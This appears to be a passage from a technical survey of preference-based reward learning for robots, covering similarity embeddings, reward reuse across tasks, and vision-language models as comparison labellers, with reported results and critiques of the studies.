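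REED's learned rewards were good enough to train new policies on the walkers. With more than 200 answers on the four-legged walker, the new policies did better than the original agents and learned faster than policies trained on the true reward. On the two-legged walker, they usually did slightly worse than the original agents, which Metcalf and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting. The robots and tasks were the same as in the comparisons, so these runs don't test transfer to new ones.

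### Asking people which behaviours are similar

The next state depends on physics, but a person may care about only a few aspects of that state. People may be unable to list these aspects, so *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) infers them from judgements of which behaviours are similar. A person watches three trajectories and picks the two that are most alike. Someone who cares about keeping a mug low and far from a laptop will pair two routes that do both, even if the routes look very different.

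The program then trains a network φ that turns each trajectory into a vector. Let D(X, Y) be the squared distance between the vectors of trajectories X and Y. If the person pairs A with B and leaves out C, the loss is

max(D(A, B) − D(A, C) + α, 0) + max(D(A, B) − D(B, C) + α, 0)

where α is a margin. With α = 1, distances of 4 between A and B and 1 from each of them to C give a loss of 8. Training reduces the loss to zero once C is at least 1 further from both A and B than they are from each other. Ordinary comparisons then train a reward on top of φ, and the same φ can serve people with different preferences.

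Bobu and colleagues tested this in a small grid world and on a simulated robot arm. The networks compressed 19 inputs into 6 numbers in the grid world and 2,037 inputs into 6 numbers on the arm. The true rewards were weighted sums of four features, such as height above the table and distance to a person. A simulated person answered 100 to 1,000 similarity questions, then 10 to 190 comparisons for each of 20 rewards.

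SIRL predicted held-out comparisons better than every alternative in both environments when it had 1,000 similarity questions. On the robot arm with only 100 similarity questions, it did no better than guessing because the program froze the poor embedding, so the comparisons couldn't improve it.

One alternative used the same number of questions to ask about preferences instead, learning the embedding by fitting the rewards of one, 10 or 50 simulated people and then reusing it for new rewards. This often did worse than starting from a network with random weights. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the pretrained networks had learned features that merely correlated with the earlier preferences. Splitting 1,000 questions among 50 people also leaves only 20 for each. The random network was still trained on the comparisons in these tests, so the result means that starting with a misleading embedding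 can be worse than starting without one.

Answering the similarity questions also takes human effort. A single reward requires 1,000 of them plus 190 comparisons, or 1,190 questions in total, and each similarity question involves watching three trajectories instead of two. If the embedding reduced the number of comparisons per reward from 190 to 50, SIRL would need fewer questions in total than comparisons alone only from the eighth reward onwards, even without counting the extra viewing time. SIRL therefore makes most sense when many people or tasks share an embedding.

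In a study of the robot arm, ten people answered 100 similarity questions each, and one embedding was trained on all 1,000 answers. Each person then answered 100 comparisons about an assigned preference. The embedding was about twice as good as a random network at predicting the two relevant features, and it led to significantly better predictions of held-out comparisons. The improvement was much smaller than in simulation. It was about the same for people whose own similarity answers were left out of the training, so the embedding can be trained on other people's answers.

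Some participants struggled to judge similarity when both features differed, as people do with comparisons that involve a trade-off. The researchers had also told them which two features mattered. Without that guidance, people might overlook a feature that becomes important later, and the embedding could then leave it out. Bobu and colleagues trained no policies, so the results don't show whether a new policy would exploit errors in the reward.

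Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025), in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, object that such questions are tedious and aren't what users came to do. Instead, they record which behaviours people try while customising a robot. In their study, 25 people browsed thousands of videos, sounds and head movements to design signals for a small wheeled robot. The program treats two behaviours a person tried as more similar to each other than to one the person ignored, and learns from these triples with a loss like SIRL's.

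In a test with 42 new people, learning a preference took fewer answers with these features than with features learned without human input. This tests generalisation to new people rather than to new states. Every behaviour in the collection also worked without errors, so the reward was never tested on failures.

### Scoring behaviour by closeness to preferred examples

Comparisons can also train an embedding that needs no separate reward model. Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, present SARA, which splits the compared pairs into a set of preferred segments and a set of rejected ones. One network encodes each segment, and a second combines the vectors of many segments into a single summary.

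In every round of training, the program splits each set at random into two halves and computes a summary of each half. Training pulls the two preferred summaries together, does the same for the two rejected ones, and pushes preferred and rejected summaries apart. Afterwards, the program encodes all the preferred segments as one vector, z*. The reward at time t is

r_t = cos(z_t, z*)

where z_t encodes the agent's behaviour up to that time. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

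This design makes SARA less sensitive to wrong answers. A bad segment that a person preferred by mistake has little in common with the rest of the preferred set, so it hardly changes the summary. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, the same mistake directly changes the rewards learned for both segments.

But breaking up the pairs also discards information. Suppose four segments are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the person compares the first with the second and the third with the fourth. The preferred set then contains the segments worth 2 and 4, and the rejected set contains those worth 1 and 3. Training treats the segment worth 2 as a good example and the segment worth 3, which is better, as a bad one, although nobody compared the two.

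Rajaram and colleagues used 100 to 500 comparisons per task, most of them labelled by people, and deliberately reversed some of the labels. They trained policies on fixed datasets of recorded hopping, walking and kitchen tasks. The table gives scores averaged over six datasets. Preference Transformer is an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model with a similar network.

| Answers reversed | 0% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
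|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARA | 77.8 | 78.0 | 77.7 | 70.7 |
| Preference Transformer | 76.8 | 77.0 | 67.0 | 61.2 |

SARA's advantage therefore comes almost entirely from the runs with many wrong answers. Policies trained on the true reward averaged 76.2, so a better reward would be hard to detect in this test. Rajaram and colleagues didn't vary the number of comparisons within a task, so the results don't show how many comparisons SARA saves.

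SARA's rewards were also more closely correlated with the true reward at every error rate. On one set of hopper recordings with no reversed answers, the correlation was 0.55 for SARA and −0.09 for Preference Transformer, yet Preference Transformer's policies scored higher, 89.6 against 80.5. A good policy trained on fixed recordings is therefore weak evidence of an accurate reward. The correlations also don't show how accurate the rewards are in new situations, because Rajaram and colleagues measured them on the recorded behaviour. In an unfamiliar state, a high cosine means only that the encoder represents the behaviour similarly to the preferred examples, possibly for the wrong reason.

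### Pretrained visual features

Robots that work from camera images can use networks already trained on millions of pictures or videos. The simplest approach freezes such a network and rewards the robot for reaching images whose embeddings are close to the goal's, but this has often worked badly. According to *Preference VLM* (2025), similarity between an image and a written goal is often too coarse a reward for manipulation, and *VLP* (2025) reports that a model trained on preferences did better than rewards from four pretrained networks.

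*Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) compares five frozen encoders from the DINOv2 and V-JEPA families, each paired with a network that predicts the effects of actions. All five ranked 32 candidate actions worse than random on a pushing task, and four of the five did so on a Meta-World task. These results are a reason for caution about relying on raw distances in an embedding, but the comparison used one training run per encoder and no learning from preferences, so it doesn't establish how good these encoders are.

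Frozen features can still contain the information a reward needs. In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on top of a frozen image encoder, DINOv3, to rank images from 24 simulated tasks. They kept the encoder's separate vector for each patch of the image, because a single summary vector can lose the positions of objects. The reward model ranked more than 80% of pairs correctly when their true rewards differed by 6% to 70% of the full range.

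Krack and colleagues also tested the reward on a task they had left out of training and on images of a real robot, and report that it generalised to both. On tasks from the training set, they used it to train policies from scratch. These tests are stricter than most in this field, but training the reward used 100,000 comparisons in each of 3,000 rounds. A program made the comparisons by ranking each pair by the known reward.

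*Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RAPL, a method that needs far fewer answers because it uses all of them to train the embedding. The idea first appeared in *What Matters to You?* (2023). In simulation, RAPL starts with an image network pretrained on ordinary photographs and retrains only the last layer, which outputs 32 numbers. A simulated person ranks three videos at a time, and training moves videos of similar quality closer together in the embedding.

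The reward then measures how closely the robot's behaviour matches an expert demonstration in this embedding. The program uses a transport plan like VOTP's to pair frames of the robot's video with frames of the demonstration, and gives each robot frame a higher reward the closer it is to its partners. The method needs demonstrations as well as rankings, and it used ten demonstrations in simulation.

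In one task, a Franka robot arm has to push two objects to a goal together instead of one at a time. In a harder version, irrelevant cubes clutter the tabletop. The table gives the rank correlation between each learned reward and the true one, averaged over 100 videos. For the last column, the methods that learned from rankings were trained only on the Franka arm, but the test videos showed a different arm, a Kuka.

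| Reward | Franka | Franka, cluttered table | Kuka |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPL, 150 rankings | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Ordinary reward model, 150 rankings | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Frozen ImageNet features | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0.12 |
| Frozen R3M features | 0.03 | −0.17 | −0.14 |
| Frozen MVP features | −0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The frozen-feature versions also used demonstrations and the same matching method, so these alone can't explain RAPL's results. Tian and colleagues found that the ordinary reward model focused on the robot arm and the background, while RAPL's embedding focused on the objects and the goal. Doubling the ordinary model's data to 300 rankings helped only slightly.

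New policies trained on RAPL's frozen reward succeeded about 70% of the time with 150 rankings, 65% with 100, 58% with 50 and 45% with 25. None of the other learned rewards led to much more than 10% success. A ranking of three videos implies three pairwise comparisons, so 25 rankings correspond to at most 75 comparisons. On the Kuka arm, RAPL's policies did about as well as policies trained on the true reward. The reward therefore transferred to an unseen robot, although the task and objects stayed the same. Only the reward relied on images, as the policies received the true positions of the objects.

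Tian and colleagues also used RAPL to improve policies on a real robot. For each of three tasks, such as picking up a cup by its handle, a person ranked 20 sets of videos. The researchers then used the learned reward to produce 200 more rankings and trained the policy on them in the same way as on pseudo-labels. The table gives the share of attempts that the person approved of, averaged over the three tasks.

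| Source of the rankings that trained the policy | Human rankings per task | Approved attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 0 | 27% |
| Ordinary reward model | 20 | 27% |
| Ordinary reward model | 60 | 50% |
| RAPL | 20 | 67% |
| Person only | 100 | 67% |

Each method made 15 attempts per task, with the objects in random positions, so the difference between 50% and 67% is uncertain. Reducing the number of rankings from 100 to 20 matters in practice because Tian and colleagues needed about a day to collect 200 rankings for one real task.

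## Reusing rewards from earlier tasks

An embedding carries features over to a new task, but learning which features matter there still takes new comparisons. A reward model from earlier tasks can also supply some of that information. If people have already compared attempts to open windows and drawers, their answers probably also favour reaching for a door's handle. Reusing those answers can greatly reduce the number of questions about the door, although the total over all tasks may be larger.

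### Training a reward model to adapt

Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, use a technique called model-agnostic meta-learning. It looks for starting weights from which a few training steps on a new task's comparisons produce a good reward. In each round, the program takes several earlier tasks. For each one, it copies the current weights, adjusts the copy by one gradient step on that task's comparisons and measures the loss afterwards. It then changes the shared starting weights to reduce the sum of these losses:

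Σᵢ L(ψ − α∇L(ψ, Dᵢ), Dᵢ)

Here ψ is the starting weights, L is the usual comparison loss, Dᵢ is the set of comparisons from task i and α is the step size.

If half the earlier tasks involve pushing a block left and half involve pushing it right, a single reward fitted to all of them would score both directions about equally. Meta-learning instead finds starting weights that a few comparisons can adapt to whichever direction the new task requires.

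For pretraining, Hejna and Sadigh used 10 Meta-World tasks with 25 variations each. A script compared 6,000 pairs of segments per variation by their true reward, for a total of 1.5 million comparisons. On a new task, the agent trained much as in PEBBLE, with 8 to 20 new comparisons every 5,000 steps. After each batch of comparisons, the program reset the reward model to its pretrained weights and adapted it to all the comparisons collected so far on that task. Skipping the reset gave worse results, though generally still better than PEBBLE's.

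On six new tasks, Hejna and Sadigh's method did about as well as PEBBLE with a twentieth of the comparisons. It matched training on the true reward on every task except Button Press. When PEBBLE was given that few comparisons, it learned nothing useful. Both methods used 25-step segments, so longer clips don't explain the difference. But Hejna and Sadigh didn't test PEBBLE with numbers of comparisons in between, so it could need less than twenty times as many as their method. On three of the tasks, their method did nearly as well with half as many comparisons.

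The method also learned to close a window from 64 answers given by one experienced user, while PEBBLE failed completely with the same number. The pretrained agent reached for objects early, which made its segments easier to compare. One of its questions showed a closed window and an open one, while PEBBLE's question at a similar stage showed two arm positions that were hard to tell apart.

In a simpler reaching task, four users gave 48 answers per method, and pretraining helped all four. Performance declined when fewer than 75% of a user's answers agreed with the true reward.

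Hejna and Sadigh also trained policies in simulation with scripted answers and moved them to a real Franka arm. With 200 comparisons, the arm stopped about 6 cm from its target on average, compared with 10 to 13 cm for PEBBLE.

### How many new tasks repay the pretraining

If pretraining takes C comparisons, and each new task takes B₀ from scratch or B₁ with pretraining, then pretraining reduces the total number of comparisons only after C / (B₀ − B₁) new tasks. The table applies this formula to the 1.5 million pretraining comparisons.

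| New task | Comparisons with pretraining | PEBBLE from scratch | New tasks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window Close, Door Close | 200 | 4,000 | 395 |
| Door Unlock, Button Press | 500 | 10,000 | 158 |
| Drawer Open | 1,000 | 20,000 | 79 |
| Sweep Into | 2,500 | 50,000 | 32 |

Across the six tasks that Hejna and Sadigh tested, pretraining saves an average of about 15,500 comparisons per task, so it takes 97 new tasks to break even. A better method of learning from scratch raises this number. If learning from scratch needed only 400 comparisons, as SURF did for opening a window, pretraining that reduced this to 200 would take 7,500 new tasks to break even.

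These figures are based on people answering the pretraining questions, which would take about 1,700 hours at four seconds each. A script can answer them instead, but only if somebody has already written a reward for every earlier task. For tasks that already have a trained policy, Hejna and Sadigh suggest generating the answers automatically by marking that policy's behaviour as preferred over that of policies for other tasks.

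Fewer pretraining comparisons might be enough, but 300 seem to be too few. In *PrefO2O*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave the same method 100 human answers on each of two or three earlier tasks and another 100 on the new one, and it did poorly throughout. They say the original method assumes roughly ten thousand labels, but the original paper's appendix reports 1.5 million.

*Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) addresses the shortage of answers per task differently. It trains one model that takes a task's comparisons as input, because fitting a separate reward to each small set of comparisons generalises poorly.

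### Identifying the task with ten questions

When the possible tasks differ in only a few respects, a robot can practise many of them beforehand and use comparisons only to find out which one the person wants. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2022) do this in *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation* with a method called ANOLE. They train one policy on many tasks, such as running in different directions, with a vector of five numbers specifying the task. Another network predicts which of two segments of behaviour a person would prefer under a given vector. For a new task, the program draws a pool of candidate vectors, the person compares ten pairs of segments, and the program keeps the vector whose predictions disagree with the fewest answers.

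If every answer were correct, each question could halve the pool, and ten questions could single out one of 1,024 candidates. But a single wrong answer would then eliminate the right candidate. ANOLE avoids this by borrowing from the mathematics of a guessing game in which some of the answers may be lies. Suppose there are K questions in total, of which at most E get wrong answers. After k answers, a candidate that contradicts m of them has the weight

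C(K − k, 0) + C(K − k, 1) + … + C(K − k, E − m)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The weight counts the ways in which the remaining answers could contain mistakes if this candidate were the right one.

With K = 10 and E = 2, every candidate starts with a weight of 1 + 10 + 45 = 56. After the first answer, a candidate that agrees with it has a weight of 1 + 9 + 36 = 46, and one that disagrees has 1 + 9 = 10. A candidate's weight reaches zero only after three answers contradict it. The program draws 100 random pairs and asks about the one whose less helpful answer would leave the smallest total weight.

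Tolerating mistakes limits how finely ANOLE can distinguish tasks. Ten questions can reduce the total weight by at most a factor of 1,024, so the pool can hold at most 18 candidates (1,024 / 56).

Ren and colleagues tested ANOLE on six families of simulated walking and running tasks. A script answered its questions and got 20% of them wrong. ANOLE did better than asking random questions and better than a search that drops a candidate after one contradiction. The simpler search did equally well when the answers had no errors. At a 20% error rate, about a third of sets of ten answers contain more than two mistakes, so some failures are unavoidable. When people answered instead of the script, they were wrong only 6.2% of the time, and the results were better.

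Ten questions are enough because ANOLE has already learned a lot from the earlier tasks. In the main experiments, the policy and the preference network both learned from the true rewards of those tasks, although a version that trained its policy on comparisons also worked. ANOLE also assumes that the robot's physics stay the same and that the new task comes from the same family as the old ones.

### Adding a correction to an existing reward

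The starting point doesn't have to come from comparisons. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, write the reward as

R(s, a) = r₀(s, a) + f(s, a, r₀(s, a))

where r₀ is a fixed prior reward and f is a network that learns a correction from comparisons. The usual loss applies to the sum, and f always lies between −1 and 1. The prior can be a rough hand-written rule, code from a language model or a reward inferred from demonstrations. For robot-arm tasks, the hand-written rule penalises the distance from the gripper to the object and from the object to its goal.

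A prior like this could help in unseen states. If no comparison shows the gripper behind the table, the learned term f may be arbitrary there, but the prior r₀ still falls as the gripper gets further from the object. Cao and colleagues report results only for policies trained alongside the reward, so it is not known whether a new policy would benefit.

The experiments used 5,000 or 10,000 scripted comparisons for the Meta-World tasks, 1,000 for a four-legged walker and 500 for a two-legged one. All three kinds of prior improved on PEBBLE with the same budgets. The advantage remained when a 5,000-comparison budget was cut to as few as 500. PEBBLE's success rate then fell below 60%, while the hand-written and language-model priors still gave at least 85%. The prior inferred from demonstrations did worse with so few comparisons because the demonstrations covered only a small part of the possible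 states.

The comparisons were still necessary, since agents trained on a prior alone succeeded at most 60% of the time on two tasks and almost never on tasks with camera images.

Five volunteers also gave 400 answers about opening a window, and the agent again learned faster with the prior than with PEBBLE. However, the volunteers were shown each segment's true total reward as a guide, so their answers are probably more accurate than unaided ones.

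Policies trained in simulation with scripted answers also worked on a physical Franka arm. After 800,000 training steps, the arm picked up a cube and moved it to a goal in 95% of attempts, compared with 0% for PEBBLE. On an easier pushing task, the success rates were closer, at 95% and 90%.

### When the prior or the earlier tasks mislead

Cao and colleagues tested a thoroughly wrong prior by reversing the sign of the hand-written rule. On Button Press, the agent still reached 100% success. The correction network takes r₀ as an input, so it could learn that low values were good. On Door Unlock, the agent also overcame the reversed prior but learned more slowly than PEBBLE, so the prior hindered learning overall.

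The correction's values in two states differ by at most 2, so if the prior r₀ favours the worse state by more than 2, no number of comparisons can put the two in the right order. Cao and colleagues therefore rescale priors that vary widely.

A plausible prior can also mislead. The language model's reward for the two-legged walker added up points for speed, upright posture and height, so a robot that stood still at the right height earned half the maximum reward. The correction first had to cancel this incentive, and the robot learned more slowly than with a prior that only rewarded an upright torso.

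Fine-tuning an old reward can work worse than keeping it fixed and adding a correction. When Cao and colleagues used comparisons for the Button Press task to fine-tune a reward learned from demonstrations, success stalled at 20%. Keeping the same reward fixed and adding a correction gave 100%. Fine-tuning switched the network to a different loss, and its gradients almost vanished.

In Hejna and Sadigh's experiments, earlier tasks caused a similar problem. A robot can close a door by slamming its arm into it, and PEBBLE made some progress this way with 100 human answers. The pretrained reward favoured grasping the handle first, a behaviour carried over from other tasks but unnecessary for this one.

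### Transferring answers to a task with none

Some methods need no human comparisons on the new task. *PEARL* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2023) matches segments from an earlier task to segments from the new one and copies the human preferences across as pseudo-labels. It can't compare the two tasks' states directly, so it matches the distances between segments within each task. Two segments that are far apart in the old task should correspond to two that are far apart in the new one.

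Distances alone may not identify the correct match. If three segments are evenly spaced from worst to best, matching them in reverse order fits the distances equally well but would make every copied answer wrong. PEARL's reward model therefore outputs an uncertainty with each reward, which makes it less sensitive to wrong labels.

PrefO2O matches pairs in a learned preference space instead. An encoder turns each segment into a vector, and a second network compresses the difference between the vectors of the two segments being compared. Training makes the compressed differences predict the human answers and gives them a similar average and spread in every earlier task. The compressed difference between a direct approach and a wandering one should then be much the same whether the arm is reaching for a window or a door.

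On the new task, the reward model starts with its weights from the earlier tasks. Each new pair gets the answer that is most common among the earlier pairs it matches. This pseudo-label counts towards training with the weight

w = v × exp(−e / ē)

where v is the share of the matched evidence that supports the chosen answer. The error e measures how badly the compression network reconstructs the new pair, and ē is its average error on the earlier tasks. A large e indicates behaviour unlike the training data. With v = 0.8, a pair with average error has a weight of 0.29, while one with four times that error has only 0.015. At first, only a fifth of each batch consists of unfamiliar pairs, and the share grows as the encoder adapts.

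Wang and colleagues tested PrefO2O on eight tasks, using 100 human answers on each of two or three earlier tasks. It matched or outperformed agents that learned from scripted comparisons about the new task itself. It could do better because its reward model started with useful weights, while the other agents started from scratch. Transferring from a different robot lowered performance by 5 to 15 percentage points. On a physical Kinova arm, PrefO2O stacked cubes in 7 of 10 attempts and placed an object in a container in 6 of 10, compared with 2 and 1 for PEARL. With both tasks combined, the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

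PrefO2O needs 200 or 300 answers in total, so it saves answers on the first new task if learning that task from scratch would take more than 300. These are also alongside tests.

### How similar the new task has to be

Nobody has a measure of task similarity that predicts how many comparisons reusing earlier tasks will save. The successful tests mostly involved closely related tasks. Hejna and Sadigh taught a running robot to move at 1.5 metres per second with about 100 comparisons, after pretraining on ten other speeds that included 1.25 and 1.75. PEBBLE fell far short of that result with 1,000 comparisons. Hejna and Sadigh expect training from scratch to work better when the new task is very different from the earlier ones.

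PrefO2O's Meta-World tasks all require the arm to approach an object. In the learned preference space, the direction separating preferred from rejected segments was most strongly associated with progress towards the object, then with a direct path, and then with smooth motion. Using only one earlier task usually gave worse results, by an amount that depended on the task. Reducing the weight of unfamiliar pairs mattered most for stacking cubes and walking, where the earlier answers barely covered the decisive behaviour. Wang and colleagues regard it as an open problem how to handle tasks that depend on a kind of behaviour absent from all the earlier ones.

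PrefO2O could also mislabel familiar behaviour if the value of that behaviour changes in the new task. If the new task is to keep the arm away from a hot pan, a direct approach to the pan would still look like the approaches people preferred before. The reconstruction error would be low, so the wrong pseudo-label would get a high weight.

Other results suggest that transfer is difficult even between related tasks. In Hwang and colleagues' transfer test, the ordinary reward model did little better than guessing. It had to infer the new reward from a written description of the task and couldn't update it afterwards, whereas PrefO2O keeps adapting to the agent's new behaviour.

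*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies new people instead of new tasks. When their preferences fell outside the range seen in training, the model could not adapt from their choices alone, but it could when it was also given the time each person took to answer.

A few comparisons on the new task can at least reveal that a transferred reward fits it poorly. A reward that predicts 90% of answers correctly will get at least 15 out of 20 right about 99% of the time, while random guessing will do so only 2% of the time. PrefO2O uses no comparisons from the new task, so it lacks this check.

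## Letting AI models answer the comparisons

Earlier answers can be reused only if they cover similar tasks. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, can supply comparisons for a task that has none yet. It receives two pictures and a sentence such as "open the drawer", and outputs which picture is closer to the goal. Many copies can run at once, so collecting tens of thousands of comparisons becomes practical.

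An AI labeller's mistakes can be harder to remove than a person's slips. Suppose 25 people compare the same two images, and each independently presses the wrong button 30% of the time. The majority is wrong about 2% of the time, and with 101 people it is wrong less than once in 50,000. If the Bradley-Terry model gives a person a 73% chance of choosing the better image, slips at this rate lower it to 59%, which makes the two rewards look closer together than they are but keeps them in the right order.

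Suppose an AI labeller is wrong on 30% of pairs because it prefers any image in which the gripper holds the drawer's handle, even to one in which the drawer is half open. Asking it about the same pair 100 more times doesn't correct the error, and neither does asking about other pairs, because the same preference affects those answers. With more comparisons, the reward model learns this preference more precisely, and the policy learns to hold the handle without opening the drawer.

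### Comparing images with RL-VLM-F

In *RL-VLM-F*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) replaced the teacher in PEBBLE with a vision-language model. Their program draws two images at random from the agent's experience and asks the model to describe them and compare how well each achieves the goal. It then prompts the model again to turn this description into a label of "first image", "second image" or "no difference", and discards pairs labelled "no difference". Skipping the description step lowered success on three of four tasks.

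The budgets ranged from 500 answers for folding a cloth to 20,000 for each of three Meta-World tasks. Gemini-Pro labelled every task except cloth folding, where it did poorly and was replaced by GPT-4V. On six of the seven tasks, agents trained on these models' answers did at least as well as agents trained on answers from the true reward. In all of these tests, the reward was learned alongside the policy. The Meta-World images also left out the robot arm to focus the labeller on the object.

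Asking the model to score single images from 0 to 1 worked worse on every task than asking it to compare images. On the drawer task, most scores were probably 0, and the reward network learned to output 0 everywhere. The model's comparisons were right more often than wrong on every task, and were generally more accurate when the images differed more in progress. The rewards learned from them were still noisy. Along an expert's successful run, they had many small dips, and on Sweep Into they didn't peak where the task was most complete.

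*Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (2024) applies the same labelling procedure to fixed recordings.

### Order bias and other errors

RL-VLM-F's prompts do much worse on recordings of real robots. Liang and colleagues used them to have GPT-5 mini compare the final frames of two recordings. The model picked the better attempt at a task 55.5% of the time, little better than guessing. When only one of the two recordings showed the right task, it picked that one 65.1% of the time.

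*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* measured the errors of two smaller models by asking them to compare every pair from a set of 100 images, in both orders. Accuracy ranged from 48% to 75% across seven tasks. On the four Meta-World tasks, the model Ovis2 chose the second image at least 80% of the time, whatever the images showed.

A systematic preference for the second image is easy to neutralise. If the program shuffles the order, the better image comes second half the time, and the bias acts like random errors. The program can also ask about each pair in both orders and keep only the answers that agree. On the window-opening task, where Ovis2's overall accuracy was 54.7%, the published counts imply that at most 639 of the 4,950 pairs would pass this check, but that about 90% of those answers would be right. On the door-opening task, the answers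 that agreed would be wrong slightly more often than right, because image order was not the model's only problem there.

### Tolerating wrong answers

One way to handle wrong answers is to change the loss. The usual loss, −ln P, grows without limit as P, the probability the reward model gave to the recorded answer, approaches zero. A noise-tolerant alternative is 1 − P, which never exceeds 1. Its values for the two possible answers to a comparison always add up to 1. If random slips reverse 30% of the answers, the expected loss is therefore

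0.7L + 0.3(1 − L) = 0.3 + 0.4L

where L is the loss on correct answers. The reward that minimises L also minimises this expression, so with enough data the slips do no harm. This argument fails if errors depend on what the images show, as with the labeller that likes a held handle.

In the shaping experiments, the tolerant loss did no better than the usual one on four Meta-World tasks. This is likely because Ovis2's order bias mainly shrinks the learned differences when the order of the options is shuffled, and shaping depends more on the ranking of those differences than on their size.

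Shaping limits the damage in a different way. The learned function becomes a potential Φ, an estimate of how close a state is to the goal, and a move from state s to state s′ earns a bonus of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the task's own reward. Here γ, the discount factor, is close to 1. If we treat it as 1, moving from a potential of 0.2 to 0.7 earns 0.5 and moving back costs 0.5, so the robot gains nothing by going back and forth. A wrong potential can slow learning, but it can't change which policy is best.

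Agents learned faster with this method than with the task's sparse success signal on all five tasks in the main comparison. Adding RL-VLM-F's reward directly to the success signal interfered with learning on three of them. When a script replaced the AI labeller on the door task, answers had to be about 60% accurate to clearly help. Even when every answer was wrong, the agent eventually learned the task. But the guarantee requires a correct success signal, and many people use comparisons because they don't have one.

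### ROVED: sending doubtful pairs to a better judge

A system can use a cheap labeller for most pairs and a better judge for the rest, instead of tolerating errors. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, ROVED. Its first labeller is LIV, a pair of networks that turn an image and a written instruction into vectors. The reward of an image is the cosine similarity between the two vectors. ROVED adds up these rewards over each 50-step segment and labels the segment with the larger total as better.

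The reward model then provides a check on each label. ROVED computes −ln P, where P is again the probability that the reward model gives to the label, and compares it with two thresholds. The upper threshold is 6.9, which corresponds to P = 0.001. The lower one changes during training, but suppose it is 2. ROVED then treats three labels as follows:

| P | −ln P | What ROVED does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | Keeps the label |
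| 0.05 | 3.0 | Treats the pair as doubtful and may send it to the judge |
| 0.0005 | 7.6 | Reverses the label |

Every 3,000 steps, ROVED labels 128 new pairs and sends at most 32 doubtful ones to the judge. The judge's answers train the reward model and also adapt the labeller. They adjust small layers added on top of the original LIV networks, which stay frozen. These layers also learn to predict which action led from one image to the next, which keeps them useful as the robot visits new states. When Ghosh and colleagues left out either the adaptation or the action prediction, success rose at first and later fell.

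Ghosh and colleagues tested ROVED on eight Meta-World tasks against PEBBLE, SURF and MRN, a method that uses the policy's performance to update the reward model. On most tasks ROVED matched PEBBLE with half as many judge queries. It needed 63.5% fewer on Button Press, 66.6% fewer on Sweep Into and 80% fewer on Drawer Open. With equal numbers of queries it also beat SURF and MRN, but they don't report how many queries those two methods would need to match it. LIV on its own failed to solve the tasks.

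An embedding adapted to one task also helped with a related one, such as opening a drawer after opening a door. With this reuse, ROVED needed 75% to 90% fewer queries than PEBBLE, at best 2,500 instead of 25,000. These figures seem to cover only the second task, so the overall reduction across both tasks is smaller.

Ghosh and colleagues call the judge in these runs an "oracle" and don't identify it further. It was probably a scripted teacher, since the budgets ran to tens of thousands of answers. In a smaller set of experiments, the judge was Gemini 1.5 Pro, and ROVED with 10,000 queries did at least as well as RL-VLM-F with 20,000. At about five seconds per query, that saves about 14 hours if the queries run one after another. LIV produces a label in under 0.009 seconds.

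The filter can miss mistakes that LIV and the reward model share. The reward model learns mostly from LIV's labels, so if LIV consistently favours a held handle, the reward model may come to favour it too. P is then high and the pair never reaches the judge. ROVED's first 250 judge answers reduce this risk because they train both models before LIV supplies any labels. Sending a few randomly chosen pairs to the judge throughout training would reduce it further.

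### Reward models trained once for many robots

RL-VLM-F and ROVED train a new reward model for each task. Robometer, the general reward model by Liang and colleagues, is meant to work on new tasks without further training. It starts from a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters and learns from 1,059,370 recordings.

In a successful recording of T frames, frame t gets a progress label of t/T, so the labels rise steadily from near 0 to 1. Failed attempts have no such labels, because the robot may get halfway and then drop the object. A comparison requires only that the failure rank below a success, so the model can learn from failures too.

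Liang and colleagues' program pairs better attempts with worse ones, videos of the right task with videos of the wrong one, and normal videos with partly rewound ones. Both videos in a pair have eight frames, so the model can't use length as a clue. People did little new labelling beyond watching ten recordings per source to mark when the task was finished, which took about two minutes. Some of the existing data included human progress scores.

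An ablation measured the effects of the comparisons and the failed recordings separately. The scores in the table are Kendall correlations, which equal the share of pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked wrongly. Without ties, a score of 0.64 means 82% of pairs are in the right order. The first column of scores comes from new scenes at three institutions, with six kinds of robot or human hand, three of which were absent from the training data. The second comes from models trained on a much smaller simulated dataset and tested on unseen simulated tasks.

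| Training | New real scenes | Unseen simulated tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Progress labels and comparisons, no failed recordings | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Progress labels, comparisons and failed recordings | 0.64 | 0.92 |

Comparisons therefore helped even when every recording was a success. Removing the rewound videos lowered the score on new real scenes the most, from 0.64 to 0.48. Removing the pairs with different tasks lowered it to 0.56, and removing the pairs with better and worse attempts lowered it to 0.59.

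Liang and colleagues also trained new policies from scratch on two of the unseen simulated tasks, closing a drawer and closing a microwave. Few studies in this field combine a retraining test and a transfer test in this way. The policies learned two to four times as efficiently as policies given only a success signal. On a real arm in a cluttered scene, the reward improved an existing policy for moving a bowl from 20% to 85% success in about 45 minutes. Success reached 55% with another reward model, RoboReward, which often assigned the maximum reward when the arm picked up the wrong object. This ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

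Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, had trained that model without comparisons. It takes a video of a whole attempt and outputs a score from 1 to 5. To create failures, their program changes the instruction paired with a successful video or cuts the video short. The training set has 45,072 examples, and a person checked each of the 2,831 test episodes.

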